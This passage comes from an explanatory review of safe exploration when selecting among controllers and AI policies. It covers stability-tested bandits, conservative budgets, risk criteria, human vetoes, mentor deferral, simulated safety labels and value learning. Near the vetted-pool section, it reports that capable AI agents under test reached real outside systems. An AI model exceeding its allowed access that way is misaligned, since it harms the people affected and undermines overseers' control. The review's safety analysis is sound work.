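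How likely this worst case is depends on the pool. Before any controller has completed a batch, Exp3-ISS chooses among the remaining ones with equal probability. The chance of drawing all the bad controllers first is about 1 in 185,000 with ten bad and ten good, but 1 in 11 with ten bad and one good. A full batch with a good controller also interrupts the growth, because doubling the state and then cutting it to 35 percent leaves it smaller than before, ignoring disturbances.

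Li and colleagues tested Exp3-ISS on a simulated quadrotor drone that had to fly to a target. The pool contained 81 controllers with different settings, and the simulation used inaccurate estimates of the drone's mass. Over 100 runs, Exp3 in batches produced large spikes and much higher regret than Exp3-ISS. They also tested an older method that stays with the first controller to pass a stability test. It did better than Exp3-ISS at first because it took fewer risks, but its regret kept growing in proportion to time because it never searched for a better controller.

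### Batches that grow longer

Exp3-ISS would reject a controller that stabilises the system slowly, because a short batch ends before the controller has had enough time to work. For example, if the inherited part of the state after t steps is 10/t of its original size, instead of shrinking by a fixed percentage at each step, a distance of 100 metres falls to 10 metres after 100 steps and to 1 metre after 1,000.

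*Online Bandit Nonlinear Control with Dynamic Batch Length and Adaptive Learning Rate* (Kim and Lavaei, 2024) therefore lengthens the batches as the run continues. Its stability test accepts any decline towards zero that the developer specifies in advance. In the long run, the average size of the state then stays within the limit that disturbances alone would set for a stable controller. The guarantee for fixed batches doesn't ensure this.

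Longer batches alone would make the exponential term grow with T. To prevent this, the method also reduces the learning rate while the state is large, so the enormous costs that follow a bad controller have less influence on later choices. The final bound multiplies the exponential term by T^{−1/3}, which is 0.01 after a million steps. Kim and Lavaei argue that some exponential cost is unavoidable, although they support this by analogy with a proof for linear systems.

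In a simulation where 53 of 81 controllers were destabilising, their method had lower regret than Exp3-ISS and kept the state steadier. In a second simulation, of a ball on a tilting beam, the two changes together stabilised the system, but neither was always enough by itself.

### Finding the matching controller from a list of models

Engineers often know more about a system than Exp3-ISS assumes. They may have several possible models of a machine, such as models for different loads, and a controller designed for each model. In supervisory switching control, a program called a supervisor selects which of these controllers to use.

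*A least-square method for non-asymptotic identification in linear switching control* (Sun and Jadbabaie, 2024) solves this problem by first detecting and removing destabilising controllers, then comparing the system's behaviour with the remaining models. The method goes through the controllers in a fixed order and may leave a destabilising one running for a number of consecutive steps that grows with N². *Online Learning for Supervisory Switching Control* (Sun and Jadbabaie, 2026) reduces the total number of steps needed to find the matching controller from order N² to order N log² N. Going from 20 controllers to 200 multiplies N² by 100 but N log² N by only about 31.

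The new method runs each controller for a fixed number of steps and then scores it 1 or 0. To remove the influence of the inherited state, the supervisor estimates the starting state from the first few measurements, treating the controller's own model as correct. It then predicts the later measurements from that estimate. The controller must pass two checks to score 1.

- **Stability.** The last measurement must be close to the prediction. If the controller destabilises the system, the error usually grows until it is too large to miss.
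- **Matching model.** The supervisor adds small random signals to the controls and fits the system's response to them by least squares. The response must agree with the model.

A UCB rule chooses the next controller from these scores, and after a set number of runs the supervisor commits to the controller it has used most. The matching controller passes the checks almost every time, so its average rises above the others. The checks can miss a bad controller. The stability check is guaranteed to catch a destabilising one at least 40 percent of the time, so the chance that five runs all miss it can be as high as 8 percent.

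The speed comes from assumptions that Exp3-ISS does not make.

- The system is linear, and its exact model is on the list.
- Each model comes with a controller that stabilises it.
- With the matching controller in charge, a short series of measurements is enough to reconstruct the state.
- Every destabilising combination of system and controller grows by at least a known percentage per step.
- The models respond differently enough to the test signals. If this difference is half as large, the supervisor may need runs four times as long.

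In return, the supervisor does not have to observe the complete state. But the guarantee no longer applies if the real machine lies between two models on the list.

The method's worst-case bound on the growth of the state is also exponential. Sun and Jadbabaie give an exponent of order N log N, which is larger than the one for Exp3-ISS because a bad controller may need several runs before its scores show that it is bad. They consider the worst case exceedingly rare, since UCB soon favours the matching controller. But the method begins by running every controller once, in order, so bad controllers next to each other on the list will run one after another.

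The researchers compared the method with a classical supervisor on a simulated system with 21 models, starting from the model furthest from the right one. The state rose less under the new method, mainly because an additional rule ended a run as soon as the error crossed the stability limit. They had tuned both supervisors for this one scenario.

This form of selection uses no ratings or costs. It finds the controller that was designed for the system as it really is. Whether that controller also behaves as its users want depends on its designer.

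## Permanent harm and rules that limit it

If a bad controller crashes the drone, no later choice can undo it. The crash counts toward regret like any other loss of score, and because regret compares long-run averages, a rare disaster hardly changes it.

Suppose the assistant's developer adds policy F, which pleases 75 percent of users, more than any other candidate. But in 1 of every 1,000 trials, F gives advice that injures someone, so it injures about ten people over 10,000 trials. The injured users press thumbs-down, but the 75 percent figure already includes their ratings. F therefore still has the highest average score, and a system that always runs it has zero regret.

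A test of ordinary length would probably cause an injury. Over the 1,530 or so trials that it takes to tell approval rates of 0.60 and 0.55 apart, the chance that F injures at least one person is

$$1-0.999^{1530}\approx 0.78.$$

Even if nobody is hurt, the developer learns little about how rare disasters are. A policy with disaster rate p has probability (1 − p)^n of completing n trials without one, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. After 1,530 clean trials, the developer can therefore conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 0.2 percent, or 1 in 500. F's rate is half of that. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 clean trials, and ruling out 1 in a million takes about three million.

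### Why trying everything ends in destruction

An agent that keeps taking a small risk of disaster will almost certainly suffer one eventually. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) show in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that some agents must keep taking such risks to learn what their designers want them to learn.

Their agent acts forever without resets and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each step. The value V of a policy is the discounted reward the agent can expect from its present situation onwards, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate,

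$$V^{*}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}(h_{<t})\to 0$$

with probability 1, where h is the history so far, π the agent's policy and V* the best value still possible. This asks for less than low regret does, because it compares the agent only with what it could still achieve. An agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal once it makes the best of the trap.

According to the theorem, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event stays accessible if recognizable situations keep coming up in which some fixed course of action would cause it with probability at least ε. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then either the agent is destroyed or it eventually loses every real opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world could hardly lose that ability without losing many others.

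The proof is by contradiction and needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven: no course of action leads to nearly maximal rewards forever.

1. Suppose that in some recurring situation the agent tries a certain course of action n times and never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent tries that course of action once more, after which every reward is 1 forever. The agent's experience fits both environments equally well.
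3. In the second environment, one more try would have a value of 1. The agent's actual value stays below that, by the No Heaven assumption, so the agent is not asymptotically optimal there. This contradicts the guarantee, which covers every environment.
4. The agent must therefore try every course of action in every recurring situation infinitely often, including the one that destroys it with probability ε. Its chance of surviving n such attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks to zero.

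A slightly weaker result holds for agents that become optimal only on average over time. Three known agents with such guarantees, including a version of Thompson sampling for general environments, explore in ways that lead to the same outcome.

The theorem sets no time limit, so if ε is one in a billion, the agent may work for a very long time before permanent harm occurs. The theorem also depends on a very demanding guarantee, since the agent has to allow for environments that reward a foolish act on the thousandth attempt after punishing it 999 times. A Bayesian agent that weighs the likely benefit of each experiment can stop experimenting.

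Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5 per step. The second either never gives a reward, to which the agent assigns a 50 percent probability, or starts giving 1 per step at some unknown time. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, versus 0.5 for never trying it. But if it still gives no reward at step 100, the chance that it ever will has fallen below 1 percent, and another try is worth at most 0.455. The agent then stops trying it and may permanently miss a better action.

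The same choice arises with a small pool of policies. UCB1's growing bonus makes the system retry every policy infinitely often, however badly it has scored. If a policy has a fixed chance of causing a permanent disaster in each trial, the disaster will eventually happen. Successive elimination can drop the dangerous policy for good, but it also has a small chance of dropping the best one.

### Letting a mentor explore

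Cohen and colleagues respond with an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. When it needs to learn, it lets a mentor choose the actions, and otherwise it does what looks best on its current beliefs. It defers to the mentor with probability

$$\beta=\sum_{m\ge1}\sum_{k=0}^{m-1}\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)}\min\Big\{1,\frac{\eta}{m}V^{\mathrm{IG}}_{m,k}\Big\}.$$

Here V^IG is the expected information gain, or how much the agent expected, as of k steps ago, its beliefs to change if the mentor acted for m steps. The constant η sets how readily the agent defers. The fractions in front add up to 1, so β is an average over shorter and longer periods of mentoring.

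Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can learn only a finite amount. If its rate of deferring, β, stayed above some minimum, it would gain infinite information, which is impossible, so β shrinks to zero. As β shrinks, Mentee's predictions of what the mentor would achieve become accurate. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor and may do better.

The researchers tested Mentee on a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20 percent chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than its mentor and more than the three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7 percent of steps.

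This mentor never made a mistake, so the test does not cover a mentor who does. Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe. Mentee can still destroy itself when it isn't exploring, if it generalizes wrongly from what it has seen. The mentor can be a person or an existing agent that people trust but that could perform better.

### A budget for trying unknown policies

Many developers have such an agent in the form of a baseline policy, meaning one already in use whose performance is known and acceptable. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) uses it to limit how much the system can lose by exploring. If μ₀ is the baseline's average score and α the permitted loss, then after every trial t the system must satisfy

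$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu(a_s)\ge(1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t.$$

Suppose the baseline is policy A, with an average score of 0.60, and the developer permits a loss of 10 percent. The system must then average at least 0.54 per trial. Each trial of A exceeds that by 0.06 on average, and this surplus accumulates. A policy the system knows nothing about might average 0, so a trial of it could fall 0.54 short. Nine trials of A build up a surplus of 9 × 0.06 = 0.54, which is enough to offset one trial of the unknown policy.

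Conservative UCB, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, makes each choice as follows.

1. It finds the policy with the highest UCB index.
2. It works out what would be left in the budget if that policy ran next. For every trial of a policy other than the baseline, past or planned, it counts only the policy's lower confidence bound, which is never less than 0.
3. If the remaining budget is not negative, it runs the policy. Otherwise it runs the baseline.

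Each trial of a new policy requires fewer trials of A as the system learns. Suppose B is the only alternative, its ratings keep averaging 0.70, and the system uses confidence intervals suited to thumbs ratings with a 5 percent chance of error. For B's first ten trials, the lower bound is 0 and each trial needs nine trials of A. After about 410 trials, the lower bound passes 0.54 and B starts adding to the budget. The system also recalculates the budget with its latest estimates, so B's early trials end up using less of it than first estimated. About 220 trials of A are enough for the whole process, which yields 22 fewer thumbs-up than running B throughout.

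A simpler method would run the baseline until the budget covers UCB's worst-case regret, then start exploring. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the worst-case regret by roughly 1/(αμ₀), or 17 in the example. Conservative UCB instead adds regret of order K/(αμ₀), ignoring logarithms, where K is the number of alternatives. They also prove that no method can avoid adding about this much regret. Halving the permitted loss therefore doubles the extra regret in the worst case.

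In the simulations, the baseline had an average reward of 0.5, one alternative had 0.6 and three had 0.4. With a permitted loss of 10 percent, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB. Another method, which had to meet the limit only at the end of the run, had lower regret but broke the limit early on.

### Why the budget doesn't prevent disasters

The budget limits lost score, and on a scale from 0 to 1 an injury lowers the score no more than a useless answer does. Policy F averages 0.75, so once the system has enough ratings of it, each further trial of F adds 0.21 to the budget. A permitted loss of 10 percent is 600 thumbs-up over 10,000 trials, and the rule applies equally whether all 600 users were merely disappointed or some were injured.

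The developer could extend the scale to score an injury at −1,000. Before running an unknown policy once, the system would then have to allow for an average that low, which requires (1,000 + 0.54)/0.06, or about 16,700, trials of the baseline. If the developer can't put a lower limit on the score, no number of baseline trials is enough.

Because the limit applies to the total, 9,000 trials of A would also allow 1,000 consecutive trials of a policy that pleases nobody, although conservative UCB would normally abandon such a policy much sooner. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which requires the expected score of every choice to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. With unrelated policies, a system that enforced this rule strictly could never start exploring, because an untried policy's lower bound is 0. It can start if the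 choices share features, as in a linear bandit, because trials of the baseline then give some information about similar choices. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) keeps the limit on the total, but its baseline is itself a policy whose action and expected score can change from round to round.

Both rules concern expected scores, so an unlucky run can still fall below the limit. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the system actually receives, for fields such as health care and investment where even an unlucky loss may be unacceptable. This limit still does not protect against harm that the score leaves out.

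The budget is also less reliable when trials change the state of the system. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that a bad policy may leave the system in a state from which even the baseline has trouble recovering. A damaged robot may earn less than 0.54 per step under A, and then running A no longer refills the budget.

### Penalizing risk in the score

Risk-averse selection ranks policies by a criterion other than average score. Cohen and colleagues list several versions from earlier work, such as adding a penalty for risk, limiting the variance of future reward, or maximizing the lowest expected reward consistent with the evidence. If the developer gives an injury a score of −20, F scores 1 on 75 percent of trials, 0 on 24.9 percent and −20 on 0.1 percent.

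| Criterion | B | F | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.70 | 0.73 | F |
| Average minus 0.1 × variance | 0.68 | 0.67 | B |
| Average of the worst 5 percent of trials | 0 | −0.40 | B |
| Worst possible score | 0 | −20 | B |

The average still favours F, because an injury would have to count as much as about 50 thumbs-up before B matched it. The other three criteria favour B. The last two do not distinguish between A, B and C, because each of these policies displeases more than 5 percent of users and so scores 0 on both.

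The table uses the true probabilities, which the system doesn't have. A rule that computes risk from observed scores can't penalize a disaster that hasn't happened yet. After 300 trials of F, there is a 74 percent chance that nobody has been hurt. If nobody has, F's record shows only thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and F looks better than B on the first two criteria and equal on the others.

Using a lower confidence bound avoids this problem, because the bound allows for scores that the system hasn't seen. For trials in which the budget is too small to explore, Wu and colleagues suggest running the policy with the highest lower bound instead of the baseline, which they consider preferable in practice. But a standard interval for scores between −20 and 1 is 21 times as wide as one for scores between 0 and 1, so it takes 441 times as many trials to become equally narrow. Each of those trials of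 F carries the risk that the developer is trying to measure.

Cautious policies are not enough either if the selector ranks them by average reward, as the walking robot's did on grass.

### Human veto and asking for help

A person monitoring the system can block a dangerous action and so prevent a disaster that was not predicted from the scores. Suppose a reviewer reads each of F's answers before the user does and catches 95 percent of the harmful ones. The disaster rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20,000, and the chance of an injury in 1,530 trials falls from 78 percent to about 7 percent. The system should count each blocked answer against the policy that wrote it, because otherwise F's record will contain only the answers the reviewer let through.

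A person must veto an action before it does harm, which takes a lot of time. A reviewer might read 1,530 short answers in a few hours, but nobody can approve each action of a robot that makes 30 decisions a second. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) reject continuous supervision for the driving task in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* because the burden would usually be too great.

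If a person can recognize risky actions as they come up, Cohen and colleagues would rather let that person veto actions than use their own agent, because a veto interferes less with an agent that otherwise works well. But they doubt that people can always recognize the risk. In a complex environment, a human mentor might never take some dangerous sequence of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might also fail to see the danger when a machine proposes it. It is then safer for the mentor to choose the actions than to approve them.

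A system that asks for help must itself detect when it needs a person. The methods Cohen and colleagues review use several triggers for these requests.

- The system predicts a high chance that the reward will fall below a set threshold.
- The present situation doesn't resemble any the system knows, or soon won't.
- The best and worst available actions have nearly the same estimated value.

Another approach restricts the system to actions that will probably let it return to its present state. The two ideas combine well. The system acts freely when it can undo the result and asks first when it can't. An email assistant could write drafts freely but ask before sending or deleting anything. If 2 percent of its trials involve such a step, it would ask about 31 times in 1,530 trials.

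Over a long run, a safeguard that only reduces the risk by a constant factor is not enough. If p_t is the remaining chance of a disaster in trial t, and the chances are independent, the probability that no disaster ever happens is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{\infty}(1-p_t),$$

which is greater than zero only if the p_t add up to a finite number. With F and the reviewer, p_t stays at 1 in 20,000, so an injury becomes more likely than not after about 14,000 trials. The risk in each trial has to keep shrinking, and quickly. A system can achieve this by asking whenever it isn't sure and remembering the answers, as long as its situations repeat.

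In one method that Cohen and colleagues describe, the system takes an action in a state only if it has observed the mentor take it there. Total regret stays finite if the mentor always has some chance of choosing the best action. This guarantee also requires a limited number of states that the system can observe completely. An assistant seldom receives the same request twice, so it has to judge whether a new request is similar enough to an old one. If a dangerous request looks familiar, the assistant won't ask for help.

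### Learning from behaviour that hasn't happened

People can often recognize an unsafe action from a description or a video, so the system may not need to take the action to learn that it is unsafe. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduced a three-stage method called ReQueST in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*.

1. The system trains a simulator on recorded behaviour.
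2. It invents short sequences of behaviour in the simulator, and a user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. A set of neural networks learns to predict the labels. The system then invents new sequences, and this continues until the user is satisfied with the predictions.
3. The agent starts work in the real environment. It plans by trying out actions in the simulator and choosing those with the highest predicted reward.

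Each invented sequence τ maximizes

$$J(\tau)+\lambda\log p(\tau),$$

where J measures how useful the user's labels would be, p is how likely the simulator considers the sequence, and λ sets how realistic it has to be. The system uses four versions of J. The first looks for sequences on which the networks disagree. The second looks for the highest predicted reward, which can reveal bad behaviour that the networks wrongly consider good. The third looks for the lowest predicted reward, so that the user sees unsafe behaviour too, and the fourth looks for sequences unlike any the user has labelled.

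In a simple navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started far from the trap in training but close to it in the test. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe position and never entered the trap. Two methods that used labels only for real movements learned to recognize none, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time. The researchers designed the task so that real movements would rarely reach the trap, and a program supplied the labels. ReQueST's simulator was also built from random movements, which might have been dangerous in a real task.

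In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the test with people. The agent saw a 3D arena through a camera and had to collect three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the simulator. Others spent 10 hours drawing curves to rate each moment of simulated clips.

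The whole process involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning. Most of these falls happened while the contractors were exploring, and the researchers expect that more careful contractors would bring the number close to zero. Leaving those falls out of the training data made no significant difference to the agent's safety. The agent collected two of the three apples on average. It also relied on a programmed bonus for eating an apple, so people did not supply the whole reward.

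In 2026, Kazantzidis and colleagues tried to reduce labelling and waiting. In their method, DROPJ, a person drives a car inside the learned simulator for about five minutes and deliberately makes mistakes. The person then watches 500 pairs of clips, marks any clips that are unsafe, and chooses the better one if both are safe. Choosing a safe clip over an unsafe one gives the strongest possible training label (1), and choosing between two safe clips gives a weaker one (0.75).

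| | ReQueST | DROPJ |
|---|---|---|
| Labels or comparisons for the best model | 3,675 | 500 |
| Time spent giving feedback | about 102 minutes | about 66 minutes |
| Time spent creating the clips | about 242 minutes of computing | about 5 minutes of driving |

DROPJ's simulator was built from recordings of 600 episodes. The researchers drove most of them safely but some unsafely on purpose, because the simulator needs examples of what goes wrong. Apart from these recordings, DROPJ's training involved no real driving, whereas a standard reinforcement learning agent spent about 50,000 steps on the grass while it learned. The paper suggests collecting unsafe examples harmlessly, for instance by letting a vehicle roll gently into foam barriers.

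In ten test drives, the car trained with safety labels spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained with plain preferences, and in most drives close to none. It also covered less of the track than the best of those cars. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that such labels make the learned reward prioritise safety. They argue that labels further from 0.5 influence the model more during training. This makes safer behaviour likely but does not limit the number of unsafe steps.

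Label errors did much more harm when the comparison included an unsafe clip. DROPJ stayed almost entirely off the grass when the researchers corrupted 60 percent of the comparisons between two safe clips. When they corrupted comparisons that included an unsafe clip, it still worked to some extent with 10 percent wrong but failed beyond 15 percent. Two people who labelled the same clips disagreed on only about 2 percent of those comparisons, not counting clips that either skipped as unclear.

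The simulator is a further weak point. The car coped when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but did much worse when they changed both. In a version with potholes and other cars, slightly lowering the weight on hitting other cars made the car hit more potholes too, because collisions pushed it into them.

These methods train a new agent, but a developer could use the same idea to screen a pool of finished policies. Each candidate would run in the learned simulator, people would label the clips, and any candidate that did something unsafe would stay out of real trials. Single written answers don't need a simulator, because the candidates can answer recorded requests and experts can read the answers without sending them to users. This would probably expose a policy that often gives dangerous advice. But F gives such advice only once in 1,000 answers, so the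 experts would need to read a few thousand of its answers or have a good idea of which requests to test.

### How far a vetted pool protects users

Choosing among pretrained policies lets the developer check every candidate before the system runs it. If no candidate ever takes a disastrous action and switching between candidates is also safe, exploration can't lead to disaster. The developer can also spend months on checks that would be impossible during a live trial, and the results stay valid because selection doesn't change the policies.

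This protection is limited by how rare a failure the checks can detect. F has a 22 percent chance of getting through 1,530 test trials without an injury. If a developer tested 20 candidates with the same disaster rate, about four would pass, and the selector would treat them as safe. A policy with a disaster rate of exactly 0.2 percent would cause about 2,000 disasters in a million trials. Stability tests on controllers can do better because instability usually shows in the measurements before the crash, whereas dangerous advice may give no such warning.

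Tests also cover only the conditions that the developer thought of. A controller that is safe on every floor in the laboratory may still fall down stairs, and a policy that has always received honest requests may behave differently when a user tries to mislead it. Selection can make this problem worse by sending a policy many more requests of a kind that was rare in its tests.

A developer who can't measure a rare failure can still limit the damage it does. A drone can have a maximum height, and an assistant can have a spending limit or permission to read files but not delete them. Such limits apply to every policy in the pool, including those with undiscovered faults. They must also apply during testing. The evaluation organization METR reported in August 2026 that capable AI agents under test had reached real outside systems that year, so a single trial may do a lot of harm.

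## Trying policies on people to learn their values

Testing the pool in advance can remove policies that would harm anyone, but not a policy that some people welcome and others find insulting. Suppose the assistant's developer adds policy H, which replies in very simple words and explains every term. It suits people who read with difficulty, but most others feel it talks down to them. If the request gives no clue about the user and the system learns only from ratings, it finds out that someone dislikes H by giving them a reply that they feel talks down to them.

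*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) says exploration is as risky as releasing an untested system, and calls the justification for taking these risks an ethical dilemma. One way to avoid trying some policies on people is to ask them about their values first.

### When every question has a cost

*Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) defines a bandit alignment problem in which the system doesn't know the outcomes of its actions or what the person wants, and incurs a penalty for every question it asks.

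In their simplest version there are N actions. Action a leads to outcome 1 with an unknown probability φ_a and otherwise to outcome 0. The person's preference for outcome 1 is θ_a, also unknown and between 0 and 1. At each step the system either takes an action and sees the outcome, or asks about an action and gets a yes with probability θ_a. The expected reward of an action is

$$\varphi_a\theta_a+(1-\varphi_a)(1-\theta_a),$$

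and each question has a reward of −1. The system never observes the reward of its actions.

For example, a policy that puts a joke in 90 percent of its replies is worth 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 to a person with θ = 0.8, but only 0.26 to one with θ = 0.2. We can measure how often the policy jokes by running it, but we can learn whether the jokes are welcome only by asking the person.

Several familiar methods do badly here. A system that asks one question every 100 trials loses at least 100 points in every 10,000 trials, however much it already knows. Epsilon-greedy with a constant ε has the same fault. An "explore then exploit" system tries every action and question equally often for τ steps, then stops exploring. Whatever τ is, the system has some chance of settling on the wrong action and losing the same amount on every trial from then on. Jeon and Van Roy see this pattern in the way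 companies train language models on human feedback before release. Their result assumes τ stays fixed as the run gets longer, so it doesn't apply to a developer who knows the run's length and explores more in longer runs.

Thompson sampling never asks a question, because it only takes actions that might be the best one, and asking has a reward of −1. UCB fails for the same reason. Without questions, the system has no information about θ, and every action has an expected reward of exactly 0.5. The best of 16 actions has an average reward of about 0.80, so over 10,000 trials Thompson sampling earns roughly 3,000 points less than always taking the best action, and it never improves.

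### Weighing loss against information

Information-directed sampling, which Russo and Van Roy proposed in 2014 for ordinary bandits, takes both considerations into account. At each step it chooses the probabilities of its actions and questions to minimize

$$\Gamma=\frac{(\text{expected loss in this step})^2}{\text{expected information gained}}.$$

The loss is measured against the best action. The information is how much the system expects the next observation to reduce its uncertainty about φ and θ. The best solution never needs to mix more than two options.

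Suppose the best action is worth 0.70. The action that now looks best has an expected loss of 0.10, and running it again would reveal nothing new. Asking a question incurs a loss of 0.70 + 1 = 1.70 and yields 0.10 units of information.

| Plan | Expected loss | Information | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 0.10 | 0 | Infinite |
| Always ask | 1.70 | 0.10 | 28.9 |
| Ask with probability 1/16 | 0.20 | 0.00625 | 6.4 |

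The third plan has the lowest ratio of any mixture. Once the expected loss of acting has fallen to 0.01, the best plan is to ask roughly once every 170 steps. The system therefore asks less often as it learns, without a preset schedule.

Jeon and Van Roy prove that its regret is at most

$$\sqrt{33\ln(4T)}\;|\mathcal A|^{3/4}\,T^{3/4},$$

where |𝒜| counts actions and questions together. The bound grows more slowly than T, but with 16 actions and 16 questions it drops below T only after about 23 billion steps.

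The simulation is more encouraging. Over ten random problems with 16 actions, the regret of information-directed sampling grew roughly with the square root of time. Two explore-then-exploit systems explored for 3,200 and 16,000 steps, or 100 and 500 steps for each action and question. Both often failed to find the best action, and their regret kept growing in proportion to time. By the averages above, exploring for 3,200 steps, divided equally between actions and questions, also loses about 3,400 points.

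The study used a simulated person in place of real people. The simulated person answers every question, its preference never changes, and its answer about one action gives no information about the others. Real people's preferences about different actions are related, and a system that uses those relations needs fewer questions and fewer bad trials.

### Generalizing from one bad reaction

If a user objects when a household robot steals candy, the robot should also avoid stealing money. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) tests whether an agent makes fewer harmful choices if it groups actions much as people do.

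The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a storekeeper or demanding a car from an orphanage. For each of ten values, 20 people scored every action from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. Another 200 people judged how similar the actions were, covering all 1,225 pairs.

The learning agent was a kernel bandit like those that link similar policies, except that its kernel linked actions.

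1. The agent receives a fixed table of similarities between the actions.
2. At each of 1,000 steps, it sees ten actions and picks one by Thompson sampling on its predicted scores.
3. It receives the human score for that action plus a little noise, and updates its predictions.
4. If the average human score is below 50, the choice counts as harmful.

The agent learned on 25 of the actions. The researchers then tested it on the other 25 without further feedback.

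They varied the similarity table in two ways. In a first simulation with invented scores, they started from a perfect table and replaced the scores behind it with random ones for up to 50 actions. Harmful choices rose as the table's quality fell, with correlations between −0.70 and −0.80 for three kinds of agent. Below a certain quality, using the table was worse than ordinary Thompson sampling without similarities.

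For the human scores, the tables came from 20 language models. The tables' agreement with people's similarity judgments ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, where 1 would be perfect. The next table shows how that agreement correlated with the results for each value.

| Value | Average score while learning | Harmful choices while learning | Harmful choices among new actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | −0.69 |
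| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | −0.56 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | −0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | −0.34 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | −0.29 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | −0.22 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | −0.58 |
| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | 0.22 |

Agents with more human-like similarities had higher average scores for all ten values and made fewer harmful choices among new actions for nine. But while learning, they made more harmful choices for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, which are some of the values where harm matters most. Wynn and colleagues explain that these agents made more choices with scores just under 50 and far fewer with scores near 0. Counting harmful choices treats 49 and 0 alike, so a developer should also record how bad each choice was.

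Difficulty was the exception among new actions. The researchers suspect that a shared notion of similarity doesn't help there because people disagree too much about which actions are difficult. A difficulty score below 50 also only means that an action is easy, which isn't harmful.

The agent made about 38 immoral choices in 1,000 steps when its table used people's own similarity judgments. In a control test where the table compared only the lengths of the descriptions, it made 594. Nine language models that chose directly from the text averaged fewer than three immoral choices each, and most averaged fewer than one, presumably because their training had already covered such judgments.

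The scores were averages from English-speaking internet users in the United States, so the experiment shows how quickly an agent learns a group's average views, not the views of one user with unusual values. A table that matches most people could even mislead the system about that user.

### When the person is still finding out

So far we have assumed that only the system is unsure what the person likes. The person can be unsure too, since someone who has never received a reply from policy B can't say whether they would like it. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this case in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019).

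In each round, the person requests an option, and the robot sees the request but may choose a different option. The person then experiences the result. The robot learns how good the result was only from what the person requests next.

If people already know what they like and make only occasional mistakes, the robot can choose whatever they have requested most often, and its total expected regret stays finite. If a person is still learning what she likes, the same rule can keep choosing the worse policy indefinitely. Suppose a user knows that policy A pleases her 60 percent of the time. Policy B would please her 70 percent of the time, so there is a 30 percent chance that its first reply disappoints her. If it does, she goes back to A and keeps requesting it. The robot treats her requests as evidence that she prefers A, although she has seen only one reply from B.

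Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can fix this if the person most often requests the option that has worked best so far. The robot must occasionally choose each option regardless of the request, less and less often over time, and otherwise follow the most common request. The person then gets enough experience with every option to request the right one.

Helping and learning can conflict here. The system has to override the user's request to show her that B is better, but it has to let her choose, even if she is likely to choose badly, to find out what she has learned. In a version where the robot either acts itself or lets the person act, the trained robot first tried the options evenly on the person's behalf, then watched what the person chose, and finally ran the option it had identified as best. The early rounds benefit the person only if enough rounds follow.

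The researchers trained such robots for simulated people who had four options and 50 rounds. The table shows the change in total reward compared with having no robot.

| How the person chooses | Robot trained for this person | Robot assumes the person already knows |
|---|---|---|
| Usually takes what has worked best so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Repeats after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
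| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| A noisy form of UCB | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Nearly optimal learning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The person in the second row learns poorly alone because they abandon a good option after a single failure. But the robot can tell from each request exactly whether the last result was good, which is all the feedback it needs. With the robot's help, this person's regret was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. A robot with the wrong model of how people learn was usually worse than no robot, and Chan and colleagues had no data on how real people would behave.

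*Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extends the problem to people who avoid risk, and treats this as a bias for the robot to correct. Someone who prefers a dependable reply to a sometimes brilliant one might not consider that preference a bias. All of these models also assume that the person's tastes don't change as the robot shows them new options.

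### Who bears the cost of exploring

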